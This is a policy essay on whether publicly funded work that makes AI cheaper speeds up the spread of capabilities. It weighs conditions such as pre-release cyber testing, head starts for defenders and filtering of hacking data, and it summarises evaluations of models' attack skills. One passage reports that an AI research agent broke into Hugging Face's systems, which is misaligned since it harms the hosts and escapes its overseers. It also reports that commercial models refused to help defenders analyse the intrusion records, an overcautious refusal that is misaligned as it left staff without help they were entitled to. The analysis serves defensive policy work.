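Even if the programme succeeds, improvements in commercial chips would reduce its effect. ARIA launched the programme in 2024 and has since said it is working with "moving targets". Suppose the new hardware is 1,000 times better value than the chips of 2024 but goes on sale only in 2034. If ordinary chips double in value for money every two years, they will be 32 times better by then. The remaining advantage of about 31-fold is worth 3.1 years, half as much as the full 1,000-fold advantage.

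### Reasons to expect a small effect

The main argument for a small effect is that the best open-weight models are only three to ten months behind the best closed models, depending on the test. Unless a subsidy also sped up the leading companies, the most it could do is close this gap, which would bring a capability to people with suitable hardware that much sooner. People with only a gaming card are perhaps 11 months behind, so for them the limit is about a year.

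No current programme looks able to close the whole gap. A public method that cuts training costs 1.3-fold might help an open-weight developer such as Moonshot release a given model about three months sooner if costs otherwise fall threefold a year, or six weeks sooner if they fall tenfold. The gain would be smaller if Moonshot would soon have found the method itself. Apertus, the Swiss public model, probably did not make any general capability available sooner, though speakers of the smaller languages it supports may have benefited.

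Private companies, which have the money to run far more experiments, also determine how fast research advances. A compute grant can speed up its recipient's work by many months without changing when anyone else gets the same capability. It is therefore much more plausible that a typical grant or published method makes capabilities spread weeks or a few months sooner than years sooner.

This argument depends on companies continuing to give their best models away, and they could stop. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta had wavered over whether to release its next models openly. Baidu had moved from closed releases towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the leading open-weight developers stopped, the newest free model would fall further behind every month. People would have to wait until they could afford to train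 a comparable model, and publicly funded methods could shorten that wait by much more than they do now.

Small gains can also add up. Ten unrelated public methods that each cut costs 1.3-fold would together cut them almost 14-fold, equivalent to about 2.4 years of progress if costs otherwise fall threefold a year. That is an upper limit, because some of the methods would overlap and companies would have found others anyway. But evaluators who looked at each programme separately could dismiss all ten as too small to matter.

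Private companies' pace also depends partly on public money, since state-owned investors have funded Zhipu. If that investment counts as a subsidy, then part of the effect of Zhipu's open-weight releases is due to public money, and that part may be larger than the effect of all the British and Canadian grants combined. But nobody knows how much later those models would have appeared without the state's money.

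## Conditions funders could attach

A government could keep paying for cheaper AI but attach conditions that limit how the results spread. These conditions bind only the recipient, so they work better for a grant that produces a model than for research that anyone can read. Whether they are worth having depends on who gains from wider access, because the unmonitored users running models on their own PCs could include both clinics and criminal groups.

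### Whom a restriction delays

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get an equivalent another way. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model, buy resold access or use a foreign release. Small hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software often can't do any of these. A restriction may therefore hold back defenders longer than the attackers it was meant to stop.

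In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. The average wait is 1 ÷ λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey uses rates of 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the chances of still having nothing are:

e^(−0.95) ≈ 0.39 for skilled attackers

e^(−0.70) ≈ 0.50 for defenders

If the developer had released the weights at the start, everyone would have had the model by then. The last column of the table shows how many people in each group would have the capability after a year only because of the release. Opportunists are people who would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to get one.

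| Group | Average wait under restriction | Have a substitute after one year | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunists | Very long | Almost none | Almost 100% |

In Commey's analysis, releasing an AI model helps defenders more than skilled attackers, but it helps opportunists most. If there are many opportunists, or each does a lot of damage, restricting access may be better even though it slows defenders down. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model behind a controlled service was the best policy in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and in 38% of those with the most.

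Because nobody can recall a released model, Commey counts the lasting losses separately. If they are large enough, restriction is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. Defenders could also find substitutes faster than attackers. At rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

All these rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long either group takes to find a substitute. Restrictions have hindered defenders in at least one real case. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to a research model it was testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands,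 so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

By Commey's reasoning, a funder's conditions on release matter mainly when the funded model can do something that free models can't. Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models when it came out, so withholding it would have delayed hardly anyone.

### Paying for hosted computing

Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and promote cloud access instead. This would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can find. It would also address the third step of the claim, that people work unobserved, because cloud companies keep some record of their customers.

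Most compute grants already do what Barnett recommends, though for other reasons, so the recommendation would change little for them. It would matter more for a programme that helped small firms buy their own computers.

Renting can be expensive for an organisation that uses a model every day. A clinic that rents a chip at US$2.50 an hour for 2,000 working hours a year pays US$5,000, twice the price of a gaming card that can run a 32-billion-parameter model. The clinic could pay less by sharing a hosted model with other customers, but patient data would then leave the building. A company that depends on a foreign provider can also lose its service overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

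A grant for hosted computing also doesn't stop the recipient from downloading the finished model and running it elsewhere. For hardware that people own, Barnett suggests building location tracking into new chips, so that a chip works only if its location can be verified. This would reveal where large numbers of chips are, but not how they are used.

### Testing a model before its weights are released

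A funder could require recipients to let a public body test a model before they publish it. This would address the second step of the claim, because the test would happen before anyone could download the model.

The British and American governments have shown that testing a model before its weights are published can be quick. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026. The two governments' testing institutes released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained full control of the target. The strongest closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

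On UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the strongest closed models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

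Neither institute had authority over Moonshot, so the results could serve as a warning to others but were not a condition of release. A funder can make its money depend on such results, but it has to decide what counts as failing. Kimi K3 would have failed a rule that a funded model be no better at hacking than the best existing open model, since it beat GLM-5.2. It would easily have passed a rule that only required it to stay behind the best closed models. The stricter rule makes more sense for a funder worried about unmonitored use, because the provider of a closed model can watch for attacks and block them.

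The computing for such tests is cheap. Commey cites AISI's estimate that one attempt at a simulated attack cost about US$46 with GLM-5.2. The experts who prepare the tests and interpret the results cost much more, and a small company would have to wait for them. To save their time, a funder could exempt any model that does worse than existing free models on public tests, unless it is specialised in an area such as biology. Testers should also try to make the model more dangerous through fine-tuning, since users can do the same. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

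### Giving defenders access first

The developer of a dangerous model could give it to selected defenders a few months before publishing the weights. This would delay the second step of the claim for everyone else. It helps only if the defenders secure their systems before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

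μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate of 0.95. Commey sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need just under five months on average. A three-month head start gives a 42% chance of success, and a one-year head start gives 70%. A longer head start adds almost nothing, because by then attackers have often found a substitute. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start would give only an 11% chance.

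OpenAI tried a delay like this with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing the largest version 264 days after announcing the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is a closer example. It gave defenders about five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 appeared. At Commey's assumed pace, roughly 65% of defenders would have had protection in place by then.

Small organisations will probably miss out on early access, since a developer will tend to choose large companies and well-known security teams. They could still benefit if the chosen defenders repair software that everyone uses. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to government and critical infrastructure operators. The announcement included no figures for how quickly the flaws are fixed. A funder that requires a head start for defenders should probably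 also pay for the repairs, because access to a model doesn't protect anyone until the fixes are installed.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous, so that it matters less who gets it. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published a rare comparison of the results with and without the change.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as the company expanded its later training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code.

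| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek, which also come from Moonshot's tests. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

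The timing may have limited the effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so Moonshot could not remove anything that Kimi K3 had already learned. Filtering the data from the start might do more, but it would require repeating the most expensive part of the training.

An independent result also suggests that the filtering was not enough. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. AISI published the result on 8 December, about five weeks after Moonshot released the weights, too late to affect the release decision.

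Moonshot's stated rule is that its open weights should not push hacking ability beyond that of the best existing models. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering a model to limit its hacking ability also makes it slightly worse at these checks. Attackers could probably restore some of the lost ability by fine-tuning the model on security material, but a small firm might lack the skills to do so.

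Filtering training data is a reasonable condition for a grant that pays for a new model. It is less useful for the many recipients who fine-tune someone else's model, because the original developer chose most of the data. Regulation may also encourage filtering. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find software flaws. If officials apply those rules to downloadable weights, Chinese developers will have a legal reason to filter their data.

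### Paying for narrower research

Funders could also prefer research that makes one kind of use cheaper, such as reading medical scans or forecasting crop yields. This addresses the first step of the claim, since costs would fall for that use and not for general-purpose models. The proposal for frugal AI in India would have much the same effect. Most small organisations would lose little if they need help with one task, but a firm that wants a cheap general assistant would gain nothing.

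Funders would have trouble predicting which research will stay narrow. Google's researchers introduced the Transformer as a better way to translate text, and a funder in 2017 might well have classed it as translation research. A method for compressing a medical model will often work on other models too.

A narrow model can also be dangerous. Heim and Koessler point out that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that the quality of their data matters more. President Biden's 2023 order set a separate compute threshold for biological models, but Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this made sense, because so many organisations could afford to train such models. For biology, a funder would do better to look at what a model is meant to design than at its training compute.

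### Changing the rules for oversight

Governments could instead adapt oversight to models that need less compute. The simplest change is to lower the compute thresholds, and the European Commission already has the power to amend the EU's. But lowering thresholds as fast as efficiency improves would soon subject almost every general-purpose model to oversight.

Heim and Koessler describe the speed of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast thresholds may need to fall. A slower reduction would be enough if society gets better at handling a capability, or if defenders gain more from it than attackers. They suggest reviewing a threshold every few months, or more often if progress speeds up.

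They also mention a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. Regulators would not have to keep revising it, but more capable models would spread beyond oversight. The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the threshold would rise 25-fold in two years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall to a ninth over the same period. Reproducing a model that had been exactly at the old threshold would then take 1/225 of the compute allowed under the new threshold.

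Duties could also depend on how a model performs in tests. In its essay with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI recommends combining compute with automated tests and expert assessments. Testing would work well for open-weight models because a regulator can download and run them without the developer's help. A first assessment can take only days, as it did for Kimi K3. But regulators can't test a private model they don't know about, so they would still need compute or some other sign to know where to look. Barnett warns that tests often miss important capabilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk.

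Epoch AI also suggests putting duties on companies instead of individual models. Regulators would then not have to decide whether the compute used to train a teacher model or a reward model counts towards a model's total. California and New York already do this in part by limiting some duties to developers with high revenue. Such rules spare small companies but don't cover what those companies or their users do.

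Governments can also regulate particular uses. A medical regulator can inspect how a clinic uses AI without knowing how much compute went into the model. This approach suits ordinary organisations that compute-based oversight misses but that already answer to some authority. None of these changes would help governments find a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, so they would still have to rely on policing and better defences.

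### Restricting research that makes AI cheaper

Barnett's argument for restricting efficiency research starts from the premise that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch even small groups of chips, and it has no reliable way to check that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore thinks governments must be able to prevent anyone from training such a model, by banning training runs above a compute limit.

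Because efficiency gains weaken that limit, Barnett concludes that governments would need to restrict some research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. The restrictions would cover work that raises general capabilities and work on training across separate sites, which SPRIND's Composite Learning competition funds. Narrow and safe uses could continue, as could the use of existing models.

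This is a plan for a possible future agreement. Barnett's current recommendations are milder and include tracking chips, monitoring their use and improving relations between the United States and China. But Barnett also says governments should act early, because nobody can predict when they will lose the ability to stop. A government that agrees could start by ending its funding for research it might later want to ban.

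One objection is that stopping public methods would also lose their benefits. Cheaper AI uses less energy and lets hospitals, universities and small firms do work they couldn't otherwise afford. If a typical public method brings capabilities forward by weeks or months, stopping it delays dangerous uses by no more than that.

A full ban would also be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests tracking the leading researchers, who are fairly few, and interviewing them regularly about their work. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and states might not let inspectors into secret military programmes. Once AI systems can do much of the research, watching researchers will achieve much less.

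Restrictions could concentrate power too. If governments stopped funding public research while companies carried on in private, a larger share of the methods would belong to the companies alone. Commey notes that a company can profit from restricting access even when this makes nobody safer, so a company's support for restrictions is weak evidence that they are needed. An agreement that also covered companies would avoid this problem, but it would give governments a great deal of control over who may do research.

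The research might also move abroad. The US government's 2025 action plan supports open-weight models and wider access to computing, and China's plan from the same year calls for open-source communities that cross borders. Neither country seems likely to accept a ban soon. Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and that leaders may change their minds if they fear a catastrophe.

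That answer supports an international agreement much better than it supports one country acting alone. If Britain or Germany withdrew its money, companies and other governments would continue the work.
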